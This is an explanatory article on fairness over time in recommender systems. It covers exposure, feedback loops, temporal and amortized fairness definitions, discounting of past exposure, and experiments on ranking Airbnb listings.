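# Fairness over time in recommender systems: sequences, timing and audits

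## What a recommender system shares out, and why a single snapshot misleads

A recommender system is software that picks and ranks the items a person is likely to want from a collection too large for anyone to browse. Streaming services use these systems to suggest films and songs, shops to suggest products, social networks to fill feeds, and job sites to recommend applicants to employers. An *item* is whatever the system recommends, and the *user* is the person who receives the recommendation. Most items also have a *provider*, such as the seller of a product, the artist who recorded a song, or the host who rents out a flat. On a job site, the applicant is both the item and the provider.

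Users want help choosing, and providers want to be seen. Visibility is scarce because a screen has few places and people look at only some of them. Fairness researchers study how a recommender system divides that visibility among providers and how evenly it spreads good recommendations among users. The system divides visibility again at every visit, so a single list may be fair when a year of lists is not, or unfair when the year as a whole is fair.

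### From score to list

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the usual design. A model trained on records of past behaviour scores each pairing of a user and an item by estimating how likely the user is to click, buy or watch. In one influential method, the model holds a list of typically 20 to 100 numbers for each user and a list of the same length for each item. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get the score. The system then shows the items with the highest scores, best first.

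Twitter made one such formula public when it released its code in 2023. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, it was the first major social media platform to do so. The system predicted the probability of each reaction a user might have to a post, multiplied each probability by a weight, and added the results. Suppose, with invented weights, that a like counts 1 and a reply counts 10. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply then scores 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, and ranks above a post with a 25% chance of a like and no chance of a reply, which scores 0.25. X, formerly Twitter, released a new version on January 20, 2026. PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* reports that this version replaces the hand-made rules with a transformer, the kind of neural network that also underlies chatbots, but still turns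 a user's history into probabilities of action and then into scores.

An item's *relevance* is how well it suits a user, and the score is the system's estimate of that relevance. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, treat relevance as a probability. If an applicant has relevance 0.77, then 77% of the employers making that search would find the applicant suitable. Sorting by relevance, known as the Probability Ranking Principle, serves users best under many common measures of usefulness, but it does not account for how the ranking affects the items.

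### Two near-equals in one list

Users look mostly at the top of a list, whatever is there. This tendency is *position bias*, and because of it an item's place largely settles its *exposure*, the chance that someone sees it. Researchers seldom observe exposure directly. They estimate it from position, often with the formula 1/log₂(1 + *j*) for place *j*, which gives these values:

| Place in the list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
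|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated exposure | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

If song A has relevance 0.80 and song B has 0.79, sorting by relevance puts A first, with exposure of 1, and B second, with 0.63. B gets 37% less exposure for being about 1% less relevant. Exposure in proportion to relevance would require B to get about 0.99 times as much as A, but the two possible orders give it either 0.63 or 1.58 times as much. Even if the songs were exactly tied, as *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (2020) points out, a system with perfect knowledge of relevance would still have to put one of them first. Only a series of lists can come close to proportional exposure. If A led in roughly 51 lists out of 100 and B in the others, their total exposure would be nearly proportional to their relevance, which is the idea of *amortized fairness*.

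The same arithmetic applies to groups. Singh and Joachims imagine six applicants for a software job, three men with relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. The men's average relevance is 0.03 higher. Sorting by relevance puts the men in the top three places, and their exposure averages 0.71, compared with 0.39 for the women. The paper says the women get 30% less exposure, but its own formula gives 45%. More accurate predictions would not change the gap in exposure, because it comes from turning scores into ranks.

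How well these numbers fit a real screen depends on its layout. *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis, 2026) analyses eye-tracking records of 87 people choosing films from carousels, the rows of thumbnails that users swipe sideways on streaming services. People looked at the top-left film on 90.8% of 2,375 screens, much as the usual formula would suggest. But attention peaked again at the top right of the first page, and on later pages it fell from right to left, probably because people had just pressed the arrow on the right. An exposure total that assumes attention falls steadily from the top left would therefore credit some films with attention they never got. The data cover one layout and one task, so they do not provide a replacement formula for every service.

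### Who deserves what

Calling the songs' unequal exposure unfair assumes that an item deserves exposure for its relevance. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, explicitly make the moral claim that the attention an item receives, divided by its relevance, should be the same for every item. They measure relevance by the system's own prediction, as the best available proxy for worthiness, and make the large assumption that this prediction is proportional to the truth. De Pasquale and colleagues note that models trained on past behaviour can underestimate creators who previously had little exposure, in which case proportional exposure perpetuates their disadvantage. Biega and colleagues also allow for equal attention regardless of relevance when one suspects the ranking of a bias that one cannot confidently correct, or when the list does not answer a query, as with election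 candidates.

Their rule is a form of *individual fairness*, which compares individual items or people and requires that similar ones get similar treatment. *Group fairness* compares averages between groups, such as men and women or large and small sellers. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) sets out two common group measures. One is the ratio of average exposures, which for the six applicants is 1.82 in favour of the men. The other divides each group's exposure by its relevance first and gives 1.75, so relevance can account for only a little of the gap. If every individual's exposure is proportional to their relevance, every group's is too, but exposure can be fair between groups and still unfair to individuals within them.

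Fairness also depends on whose interests are at stake. *Provider fairness* usually concerns exposure, because exposure leads to sales, royalties or job interviews. *User fairness* usually concerns the quality of the recommendations, such as whether they suit older users as well as they suit younger ones. Improving one can worsen the other. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2025) gives the example of a film service that recommends niche titles to everybody, which makes exposure more equal but gives many users films they do not want.

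### The feedback loop

Whatever a list does to its items also affects the lists that follow. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Fairness-aware Recommender Systems*, divide the cycle into collecting data, training a model and showing results. With the user's part written out, it has four steps:

1. The system scores the items and shows a list.
2. Users react, mostly to what they see near the top.
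3. The system records the reactions. An item that nobody noticed leaves the same record as an item that nobody liked.
4. The operator trains the model on the new records, and the new scores decide the next list.

In the two-song example, suppose 1,000 people receive the list with A on top. All of them see A and 80% click, giving A 800 clicks. Only about 630 see B and 79% of those click, giving B about 498. A model that divided clicks by the number of lists would estimate A's relevance at 0.80 and B's at 0.50, a difference of 0.30 when the true difference is 0.01. B may then drop below songs that suit listeners far less well.

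Engineers can correct for this by dividing out the estimated exposure. They usually assume that once a user has looked at an item, its position no longer affects whether the user clicks. In Kang and colleagues' carousels, however, among films in the second column that people had looked at, 3.9% in the first row got a click, compared with 1.3% in the sixth, although the designers had put the rows in random order. All the participants saw the same thirty screens, so a few attractive films could explain part of that difference. If position does still affect clicks after a user has looked, correcting for exposure alone leaves the top row's scores too high.

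Users are also subject to a feedback loop. De Pasquale and colleagues explain that when a model predicts a group's tastes poorly, people in that group get less relevant recommendations and engage less. The system then has less data about the people it already serves worst.

### A balanced list and a growing gap

A single list can also make a system look fairer than it is. Suppose two record labels have three songs each, all equally relevant. The first label's songs take places 1, 5 and 6, and the second label's take places 2, 3 and 4. By the formula above, the labels get 53% and 47% of the exposure, which most people would consider balanced. If the service shows the same list every day for a hundred days, the labels' split stays the same, but the song in first place accumulates 100 units of exposure and the song in last place only 36. The artist in last place loses out every day, and checking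 the labels' shares on any one day would not reveal it.

When recommendations change the people or items involved, a gap between groups can widen even while their exposure stays balanced. Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*, simulated a social network that suggests people to connect with, so its members are both users and items. Of the 1,000 members, 65% belonged to a majority group, which began with about 30% more connections on average than the minority. After 2,500 steps with no fairness rule, majority members had received 75.5% of the exposure and had about 60% more connections than minority members.

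The researchers then required each list to give the two groups equal average exposure. The majority's share fell to 66.3%, close to its 65% of the population. The gap in network size kept growing, but more slowly, and the average minority member ended with about two more connections than without the rule. Majority members asked for recommendations more often because they had larger networks, and suggestions involving them were more likely to lead to a connection. A second rule equalized the expected number of connections gained by being recommended. Under this rule, the majority made up 65.4% of the people whom others connected with after a recommendation, but when the researchers counted both people in each connection, the majority's share was 68.7%.

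Akpinar and colleagues describe an "illusion of fairness". Their simulation assumes that well-connected members connect more readily, so it shows that equal exposure and growing inequality can occur together, but not how often they do on real networks. A simplified mathematical model in the same paper gives a consistent result, with equal exposure moving the minority's long-run share of connections closer to its share of the population but making the two equal only in special cases. In the simulation, exposure was nearly balanced over the whole run as well as in each list, so revealing the problem required counting connections rather than measuring exposure for longer.

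The same problem arises in other areas of automated decision-making. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) reviews work on decisions that change the population they apply to. It reports, as a central finding, that imposing fairness at each round may fail to achieve fairness over the full period, or may even harm the disadvantaged group.

### What the usual measures miss

Most research on recommender fairness relies on *offline* measures, which researchers compute from stored data without trying the system on live users. Rampisela examined more than 29 of them and found faults in the formulas. Some give nearly perfect scores even when exposure is highly unequal. Another counts only the share of the catalogue that appears in at least one list, so it does not capture repetition, which matters most over a sequence. If the catalogue has ten films and two users each get three with no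 overlap, six films appear once each and the score is 0.6. The score is also 0.6 if three users get three films each, with one film in all three lists, another in two, and four others in one list each.

Group averages also hide differences between individuals. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) applied the same measures to groups of users and to individuals on three datasets, and found that recommendations could be highly fair to groups and very unfair to individuals. One illustration used the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and approaches 1 when one party gets everything. For recommendation quality, the index was 0.037 between two groups and 0.446 across the 912 people in them. The researchers picked those groups by hand, and one had only 11 members, so the size of the contrast is not typical. The contrast arose because quality varied widely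 within each group and averaging cancelled out that variation, which can happen with other groups too.

Rampisela's study mostly deals with fairness at a fixed point in time and leaves a thorough examination of measures over many rounds to future work. Stored data also limit what even a good formula can measure, because they record only what users did with the lists they were shown. They don't show how a different ranking would have changed users' clicks and the model trained on them, or whether it would have kept some creators and users who have since left the platform.

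## Ways to define fairness over a sequence of recommendations

A rule for fairness over many recommendations has to specify when to measure, where the count begins and how much each recommendation counts. The same history can be fair under one set of choices and unfair under another. Suppose two equally relevant creators, A and B, compete for one featured place on a streaming service's home page, and the service fills that place eight times. Each appearance brings the same exposure, so exposure in proportion to relevance means four appearances each. The orders AAAABBBB and ABABABAB both meet that target by the end, but A leads by four appearances halfway through the first and never leads by more than one in the second.

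Researchers have no settled names for these differences. In their survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that researchers use "long-term", "temporal", "sequential" and "dynamic" fairness as synonyms, although the terms cover different things. Some definitions in the survey compare how much effort groups need to obtain a good decision, and others trace how one decision changes the people who face the next. The definitions most relevant to exposure compare what each party has received so far.

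### When to measure

In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) classify such comparisons. Their opening example has the same structure as the two orders above. A programme delivers 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. It can send 20,000 a month to one country for two months and then to the other, or 10,000 a month to each for all four months. Both countries end with 40,000 doses, but under the first schedule one of them waits two months while people fall ill.

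A definition in this taxonomy has three parts. A *status function* turns the history so far into one number for each party, such as the slots each creator has received. An *aggregation function* turns those numbers into a fairness score. A *filter* selects the moments at which the score is evaluated. If the score is the gap *g*(*t*), A's slots minus B's after slot *t*, the main definitions give these results. The definition in the first row doesn't use history and is not part of the taxonomy.

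| Definition | What it measures | AAAABBBB | ABABABAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair at every step | The gap within each slot on its own | 1 each time | 1 each time |
| Long-term | *g*(8), after the last slot | 0 | 0 |
| Periodic, with period 4 | *g*(4) and *g*(8) | 4, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Anytime | *g*(1), *g*(2) and so on to *g*(8) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 |
| Bounded | The gap whenever a chosen condition holds, here each time A has received two more slots | 2, 4 | 1, 1 |

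Shuffling the slots cannot change the results in the first two rows. The results in the other three depend on order. Periodic fairness depends on order only at the checkpoints, so a service could let a gap of any size build up between checkpoints.

Judging a whole sequence requires combining its gaps into one measure. The average gap is 2 in the first order and 0.5 in the second, ABABABAB, and the largest gaps are 4 and 1. Neither measure shows who was behind. Whenever there is a gap in ABABABAB, B is behind. The order ABBAABBA has the same average and largest gap, but the creators take turns being ahead. To capture this difference, Alamdari and colleagues also subtract the parties' average status from each party's status and add up the results over time. B's total is −2 under ABABABAB and 0 under ABBAABBA.

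When the service fills only one slot at a time, fairness at every step can only mean giving both creators an equal chance, for example by tossing a fair coin. Eight tosses produce a four–four split only 27% of the time, and 29% of the time one creator gets six or more slots. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) point out in *Energy Shields for Fairness* that, in general, a rule can be fair in expectation while its actual decisions over a short period are badly skewed.

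### Where the count begins

In Alamdari and colleagues' definitions, every count starts at the first decision, but a regulator or company may prefer to count within a window, such as a quarter. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) allows this by defining fairness over the history between any two chosen times. In AAAABBBB, slots 1 to 4 all go to A, slots 3 to 6 divide evenly, and slots 5 to 8 all go to B, so anyone free to choose the dates can choose which of these results to report. A moving window, which covers the latest four slots and is checked after each new one, removes that freedom. The largest gap in any such window is 4 for AAAABBBB and 0 for ABABABAB.

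If success rates are counted separately in each window, every window can be fair even when the full sequence is not. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample, adapted here to the two creators. Suppose that in the first week A submits one video for promotion and B submits nine, and the service promotes none. In the second week, A submits nine and B submits one, and the service promotes all ten. The creators have equal success rates each week, 0% in the first and 100% in the second. Over the two weeks, though, the service has promoted 90% of A's videos and 10% of B's. This problem cannot arise if the creators submit the same number of videos as each other in every window.

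Adding up the weekly gaps would not reveal the long-term disparity either, since each gap is zero. Gohar and colleagues describe a measure that does, the Equal Long-term Benefit Rate. It divides the total each group received over the whole period by the total that group was eligible for.

*Fairness Shields* also tests how much it matters to carry the count forward from one period to the next. A *shield* is a program that monitors another system's decisions and overrides some of them to meet a fairness rule. The researchers ran shields on classifiers for tasks such as lending, over ten periods of 50 decisions each. When the shield reused the same plan each period and ignored earlier periods, the cumulative acceptance rates of two groups stayed close enough to meet the rule in 95.7% of runs. When it recalculated the plan from the full history, the rates met the rule in every run. Under a second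 rule, which compared acceptance rates only among qualified people, both versions met it in every run. The counterexample was therefore uncommon in these data, but they did not come from a recommender, where the supply of new items from each provider can vary much more.

Overriding decisions to equalize acceptance rates also reduced accuracy, by at most about 9% over a single horizon of 100 decisions with a permitted gap of 0.1. Under the rule about qualified people, with a horizon of 75, accuracy fell by more than 50% on a German credit dataset.

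### Tolerances and limits

In practice, fairness rules allow some deviation. In *Energy Shields for Fairness*, Cano and colleagues define *running fairness* as keeping a party's share of all decisions so far within a band, for example between 0.4 and 0.6. The requirement applies only after a *burn-in* period, because A's share after the first slot is always 0 or 1. ABABABAB stays within the band from slot 4 onwards and AAAABBBB from slot 7, so both orders pass with a burn-in of seven slots.

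A band on shares also allows the gap between A's and B's slot counts to keep growing. After 1,000 slots, a 60–40 split is inside the band but leaves B 200 slots behind. Cano and colleagues therefore add *limit fairness*, which requires the share to approach a target, such as one half, as the sequence continues indefinitely. Alternating between A and B forever satisfies both requirements. A shield that intervenes only when the share is about to leave the band keeps it inside, but may leave A near 60% indefinitely.

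Their alternative overrides decisions at random, more often the further the share has drifted from its target. If the original system would pick A 65% of the time, bringing A's share to one half means overriding 15% of decisions in the long run. The proof assumes that the 65% stays fixed. If that rate keeps changing, as it would when an operator retrains a recommender, the method can hold the share within an interval but cannot guarantee that it settles on the target.

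The two requirements also differ in how easily they can be enforced. One bad moment after the burn-in is enough to prove a breach of running fairness, but no finite record can prove a breach of limit fairness, because even a million slots in a row for A could be followed by enough slots for B.

### Why fairness needs memory

A decision problem is *Markovian* if choosing well requires knowing only the current state, not how it was reached. Alamdari and colleagues argue that fairness is in general *non-Markovian*. After four slots, the home page, the audience and the creators' relevance could be the same whether the order so far was AAAA or ABAB. But a service that wants equal totals should give B all four remaining slots after AAAA and split them evenly after ABAB. A program that takes only the current state as input would have to treat the two cases alike.

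The remedy is to include the relevant part of the history in the state. For equal totals between two creators, the program needs to store only the gap. For periodic fairness, it also needs a counter for how far the current period has run. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough exactly when the status function has finitely many values and a machine with finitely many states can work out the correct value by reading the history. Totals that can grow without limit do not meet this condition, though a service with a fixed end date can still store them.

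Memory makes the program's task harder to learn, because it must learn what to do for each possible past as well as each possible present. Alamdari and colleagues make this easier with FairQCM, a method for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Because the designer already knows how an action changes the stored totals, FairQCM can calculate after each real decision what the same decision would have led to if the earlier totals had been different, and learn from those hypothetical cases too. In a simulated shop that hands out 100 doughnuts, one at a time, among five customers who are not always at the counter, FairQCM learned fairer allocations than the other learning methods tested.

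### Early exposure and old exposure

Counting slots equally assumes that the first is worth as much as the eighth. Early exposure may be worth more, since early clicks raise an item's later scores. One remedy is to multiply a slot's value by 0.9 for each step after the first, which makes the eighth slot worth 0.48. AAAABBBB then gives A 3.44 and B 2.26. Alternating (ABABABAB) narrows the gap to 3.00 against 2.70, with A still ahead because it comes first in every pair. ABBAABBA nearly closes the gap, at 2.86 against 2.83.

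When items arrive at different times, such weights should depend on each item's age, not the age of the service. *Revisiting Fairness-aware Interactive Recommendation* (2025) proposes a similar approach. Its system predicts whether an item is in a growth, mature or declining stage and adjusts its exposure accordingly, on the grounds that items need different amounts of exposure at different stages.

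Discounting *old* exposure applies the same factor in the opposite direction. The latest slot counts in full, the one before it counts 0.9, and so on back. After AAAABBBB, the discounted totals are 2.26 for A and 3.44 for B, so a service trying to balance them would give slot 9 to A, even though A has already had the more valuable early slots. Under early weighting, the same eight slots leave B behind and entitled to compensation. Early weights reflect how much exposure is worth to a creator, while the memory discount sets how long a past imbalance should affect new decisions. The phrase "a discount of 0.9 per step" could describe either one, so it is ambiguous if a policy gives no further detail.

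### What discounting solves

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, make the case for discounting the past. Their rule for each party is

new total = γ × old total + latest gain,

where γ lies between 0 and 1. A value of 1 is perfect recall, and 0 ignores everything before the current step.

The argument is mainly about computation. Suppose a party can gain at most 1 per step and the program rounds totals to whole numbers. Under perfect recall, each party's total has about 10,000 possible values after 10,000 steps, so ten parties have about 10⁴⁰ possible combinations. With γ = 0.9, no total can exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the number of combinations stays near 10¹⁰ however long the sequence runs. Storing averages instead of totals also keeps the numbers small, but the program must then store the number of steps too. After 10,000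 steps, each new gain barely changes the average, so the program has almost nothing to learn from.

Kumar and Yeoh tested this in a simulation that allocated two resources among ten parties at each step. Two parties always valued the resources highly, so a program that maximized only total value would keep choosing them. The researchers trained a standard reinforcement learning program on sequences of 100 to 10,000 steps, ten times for each setting. With perfect recall, the program learned to share fairly on sequences of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it was no fairer than a program with no memory. Programs with a suitable discount kept inequality low at every length. A discount factor of 0.99 worked for both fairness goals in the study. A factor of 0.9 worked for one goal but discounted the past too heavily for the other, which rewarded only improvements for the worst-off party.

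Kumar and Yeoh measured final inequality on full, undiscounted totals, so the discounted programs did not succeed merely because older unfairness was left out of the score. But each program had one million training steps, which allows 10,000 practice runs at the shortest length and only 100 at the longest. Kumar and Yeoh note that some of the weaker programs seemed to be catching up when training stopped, which suggests that perfect recall makes learning very slow but not impossible. They also did not try storing only the gaps between parties. When two creators take turns being recommended, their totals grow without limit but the gap is always 0 or 1, so a service that wants equal totals may not need to discount past recommendations.

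Discounting also changes how a service treats newcomers. In an example from Kumar and Yeoh, party A is alone for ten steps before party B joins. If A has had ten slots by then, a service that doesn't discount past slots gives B the next ten, although nobody wronged B. With γ = 0.9, B's discounted total overtakes A's after five.

The *half-life* of a past slot, the number of steps after which its weight has halved, is about 7 steps for a factor of 0.9 and 69 for 0.99. How long that takes depends on how often the site makes recommendations. At 1,000 an hour, 69 steps take about four minutes, and at ten a day they take about a week. All the definitions so far are ambiguous in the same way unless they specify whether they count recommendations or calendar time. A monthly check may cover ten recommendations or ten million, while a check after every million recommendations could happen twice in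 a day or once in a year.

### The objection about old wrongs

A shorter memory also means that a party who lost out long ago loses its claim to be compensated. *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems* (Torres, Zehtabi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two lecturers share three courses each semester. After four semesters, one has taught 8.5 courses and the other 3.5. If the department splits the work evenly from then on, the gap of five courses never closes. The paper scores fairness as 1 minus the gap divided by the total number of courses, with older semesters discounted. With discount factors of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9, the score reaches 0.99 after 2, 5 and 26 semesters respectively, even though the overworked lecturer has not been compensated.

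Their undiscounted score has a milder form of the same fault. It rises to about 0.9 after ten semesters of evenly split work, because the unchanged gap becomes a smaller share of the total. A scheduler that maximizes this score would close the gap by giving the second lecturer all three courses in the next semester and 2.5 in the one after. The fault appears when a department allocates work by some other rule and uses the score only to check the result.

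Kumar and Yeoh defend forgetting partly by citing psychological research in which people judge distant events less harshly and forgive old offences more readily. That research describes how people tend to judge, but it does not establish that the injured party's claim has lapsed. Kumar and Yeoh themselves say that perfect recall is especially relevant in areas such as long-term healthcare and education funding, where addressing past disparities is crucial. Their experiment could not test whether forgetting overlooks old disparities, because the same two parties had the advantage throughout, which made recent history a good guide to the whole. That would not be true on a platform that had given some creators too little exposure for years and then stopped doing so.

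### For and against fairness at every step

Requiring each decision to be fair by itself avoids most of these difficulties. Nobody has to choose a window or maintain a memory of past decisions, and an outsider can check any single list. Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Achieving Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Decision Making*, add a legal reason. Laws such as the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbid race, age or religion from influencing a lending decision, and a lender cannot excuse one biased refusal by pointing to a generous approval later.

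The argument is strongest when the people change from one step to the next. A job site could neglect the women who apply in January, favour those who apply in June, and still give women and men equal exposure over the year. The January applicants would get nothing from this, because making up a shortfall later works only if the people who suffered it are still there.

For creators who stay, requiring fairness at every step can prevent the service from making up for earlier imbalances. Gohar and colleagues describe *meritocratic fairness*, under which a program may never give a less qualified candidate a better chance than a more qualified one. Since A and B are equally relevant, they must have equal chances in every slot. This rules out strict alternation, which gives one creator a 100% chance in each slot. It also forbids favouring B after AAAA, so on average B stays four slots behind.

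Feedback is a further difficulty. In Akpinar and colleagues' simulated social network, the gap in connections grew even with equal exposure in each list, and Gohar and colleagues report a similar problem in lending. In a 2018 model by Liu and colleagues, two common fairness rules for a single round of loans could each raise a disadvantaged group's average credit score, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the circumstances.

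Hu and Zhang require both short-term and long-term fairness. Their short-term constraint limits the direct effect of a characteristic such as race on each decision. Their long-term constraint limits its indirect effect through things earlier decisions changed, such as a credit score damaged by a bad loan. The program then predicts as accurately as it can within both limits. On synthetic and partly synthetic data, this method kept decisions fair over several rounds, while unfairness grew under a short-term constraint alone. The method depends on a causal model of how each decision changes people, and the operator of a recommender would have to estimate that model from its own records.

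It is still unclear how much the two aims conflict in practice, and Gohar and colleagues list this among the field's open problems. De Pasquale and colleagues suggest that recommenders use a fast controller to handle individual rankings and a slower process to choose the exposure target the controller has to meet.

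## Airbnb listings: sharing attention over many rankings

In 2018, Biega and colleagues introduced amortized fairness to ranking research. They proposed it for sites where hosts, drivers and sellers compete to be seen, and tested it on Airbnb listings. Singh and Joachims were developing a related probabilistic method at the same time.

*Equity of amortized attention* requires every listing to have the same ratio of total exposure to total relevance, with both totals taken over all the rankings so far.

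### Keeping accounts, with a floor under quality

The method scales the numbers so that each ranking hands out one unit of exposure and one unit of relevance in all. A listing's total relevance, *R*, is then the exposure it has earned, and its total exposure, *A*, is what it has received. Unfairness is the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

unfairness = |*A*₁ − *R*₁| + |*A*₂ − *R*₂| + … + |*A*ₙ − *R*ₙ|.

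Giving a listing the attention it is due sometimes means placing it above a more relevant one, which makes the ranking worse for the user. A *quality floor*, written θ, limits how much worse. The program adds up the relevance of the listings in the top places, giving lower places less weight, and divides the sum by the original order's total. This ratio must be at least θ. A floor of 1 permits only swaps between tied listings, and a floor of 0 permits any order. An operator could instead cap unfairness and maximize quality, but Biega and colleagues chose the floor because quality measures are easier to interpret.

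Searches arrive one at a time and nobody knows which will come next, so the algorithm solves a new problem for each one. The problem is an *integer linear program*, in which the unknowns must be whole numbers. Here each unknown is 1 if a particular listing takes a particular place and 0 if it doesn't. The solution is the arrangement with the lowest total unfairness after this search that gives every listing one place and respects the floor.

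Boston has 3,944 listings, so each search involves 15.6 million unknowns. The researchers therefore reordered only 100 candidates each time, choosing the few most relevant listings and those owed the most exposure.

### Three listings, six searches

Suppose three flats have relevance 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, and users see only the first result, so the flat ranked first receives the whole unit of exposure. With a ranking-quality floor of 0.90, the program gives first place to the flat whose total exposure so far falls furthest short of its total relevance.

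| Search | Earned so far (A, B, C) | First place | Received so far (A, B, C) | Unfairness | Unfairness if A always leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 | A | 1, 0, 0 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0.70, 0.66, 0.64 | B | 1, 1, 0 | 1.28 | 2.60 |
| 3 | 1.05, 0.99, 0.96 | C | 1, 1, 1 | 0.10 | 3.90 |
| 4 | 1.40, 1.32, 1.28 | A | 2, 1, 1 | 1.20 | 5.20 |
| 5 | 1.75, 1.65, 1.60 | B | 2, 2, 1 | 1.20 | 6.50 |
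| 6 | 2.10, 1.98, 1.92 | C | 2, 2, 2 | 0.20 | 7.80 |

Unfairness falls almost to zero after every third search and rises again in between. The small remainder grows because A has earned slightly more than an equal share, so A eventually gets an extra turn. After 100 searches, unfairness can reach exactly zero if the turns are split 35, 33 and 32.

Small changes to the floor change the result. By the paper's formula, a list with B first has a quality of 0.94 and a list with C first has 0.90. With a floor of 0.92, only A and B ever rank first, and unfairness reaches 3.84 after six searches. With a floor of 0.95, A always ranks first. Biega and colleagues mention that an operator could instead apply the floor to the average quality over many rankings. The full rotation in the table averages about 0.95, so a floor of 0.92 applied this way would let C take its turns.

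### A cycle as long as the catalogue

The researchers downloaded public data on 3,944 listings in Boston, 1,728 in Geneva and 4,529 in Hong Kong. They used guests' review ratings to measure relevance and repeated one ranking 20,000 times for each city, as if guests kept making the same search. They did not use Airbnb's own ranking algorithm, and they calculated exposure with a formula rather than by observing guests.

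When only the first result was visible, ranking purely by relevance made unfairness grow linearly, as in the last column of the table. Reordering with no quality floor kept unfairness from growing over the long run, but brought it close to zero only about once every *n* searches, where *n* is the number of listings. The 20,000 searches therefore covered about five cycles in Boston, eleven in Geneva and four in Hong Kong.

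No algorithm could make the cycle much shorter, because giving each of the 3,944 listings one turn in a single visible place takes 3,944 searches. If all the Boston listings were equally relevant, unfairness would peak at 1,972 units halfway through each cycle, when half of them had had a turn. A host who left the site then might have received no attention, even though the system was working as designed.

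Over a window much shorter than a cycle, the measure gives nearly the same value whether a system rotates listings or keeps the same ranking. After 39 searches among equally relevant Boston listings, unfairness would be 77.2 if 39 different listings had each led once, and 78.0 if the same listing had led every time. The values are close because in both cases nearly all the exposure has gone to listings that had earned very little of it so far. Biega and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores how unfairness is spread among individuals.

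The window for a fairness rule should therefore depend on the size of the catalogue. At 100 searches a day, a cycle would take 17 days in Geneva, 39 in Boston and 45 in Hong Kong, so a monthly check would cover a full cycle only in Geneva. The timing of the check within a cycle also matters less when the window is longer. Halfway through the first cycle, the imbalance equals all the exposure given so far, but after ten and a half cycles it is only about 5% of the total.

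The regular dips depend on two features of the experiment. First, only one place in the ranking was visible, which fits a ride-hailing app that offers one driver better than a page of flats. The dips became less pronounced when the researchers spread exposure over the top five places, with each place getting half as much as the one above it. Second, the ratings were nearly equal, so fairness required roughly equal turns in the visible place. In artificial data where relevance fell exponentially down the list, any floor of 0.5 or higher prevented the item in the single visible place from changing.

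Some of the remaining unfairness arose because the program, as a shortcut, considered only 100 candidates. In some runs, all the listings owed a lot of attention were too poorly rated to rank first without pushing ranking quality below the floor. The program then kept putting the most relevant listing first, and unfairness grew at a constant rate until better-rated listings were owed enough attention to become candidates. In one Boston run, they began to become candidates only around the 17,000th search.

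Ranking quality often stayed above the floor. In Boston, quality was perfect at first, while the program rotated listings that tied for the top rating, and quality periodically returned to that level. Unfairness was lower when the researchers cycled through seven rankings, based on ratings for things such as cleanliness, location and value. These ratings contained more ties, and a listing that did poorly in one ranking could do well in another. With these seven rankings, even a floor of 1 worked very well.

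For a search that many people repeat, an operator can also fix the mixture of rankings in advance. *Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings* (2022) first finds the ways to divide exposure for which no other division is both fairer and more useful. It then finds which rankings to show, and in what proportions, to produce the chosen division on average. For the three flats, the lists led by A, B and C would appear 35%, 33% and 32% of the time. The operator doesn't have to solve a new problem at every search, but still needs enough searches to show the lists in those proportions.

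### People who seldom appear

In the Airbnb tests, every listing was eligible in every ranking. Biega and colleagues also used a log of about 20,000 searches on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Each search retrieved 500 answers, and the aim was to treat the people who wrote them fairly. Each writer appeared in relatively few rankings, and the algorithm can move writers up only in searches where they appear, so the researchers concluded that fairness needs a longer window in such cases.

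If 500 equally relevant writers compete for one visible place, each is due 1/500 of a unit of exposure per search. A writer who has been a candidate in four searches is due 0.008 units, so a single turn at the top would give that writer 0.992 units too much. A writer is due a full turn only after being a candidate in 500 searches. For someone who is a candidate in one search out of every hundred, that would take 50,000 searches, more than the whole log contains. Spreading exposure over several places would shorten the wait, but a specialist whose subject rarely comes up would still wait far longer than a generalist.

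Combining the accounts of all of a provider's items gives more frequent chances to correct a shortfall in exposure. It also entitles a host with twenty flats to far more exposure than a host with one. Biega and colleagues leave policymakers to decide whether that is fair.

### Whether a rating measures desert

All these accounts assume that relevance measures what a listing deserves. Biega and colleagues converted ratings to relevance in direct proportion, so a flat rated 80 out of 100 deserves 80% as much exposure as one with a perfect score. But guests' ratings cluster near the top of the scale, and a flat rated 80 may be among the least attractive in the city. Under a steeper conversion, it would deserve much less exposure. The paper allows for other conversions if the platform knows more about how ratings relate to worth, but the choice largely determines how much rotation fairness requires.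 Ratings also can't be used to judge a new flat with no reviews.

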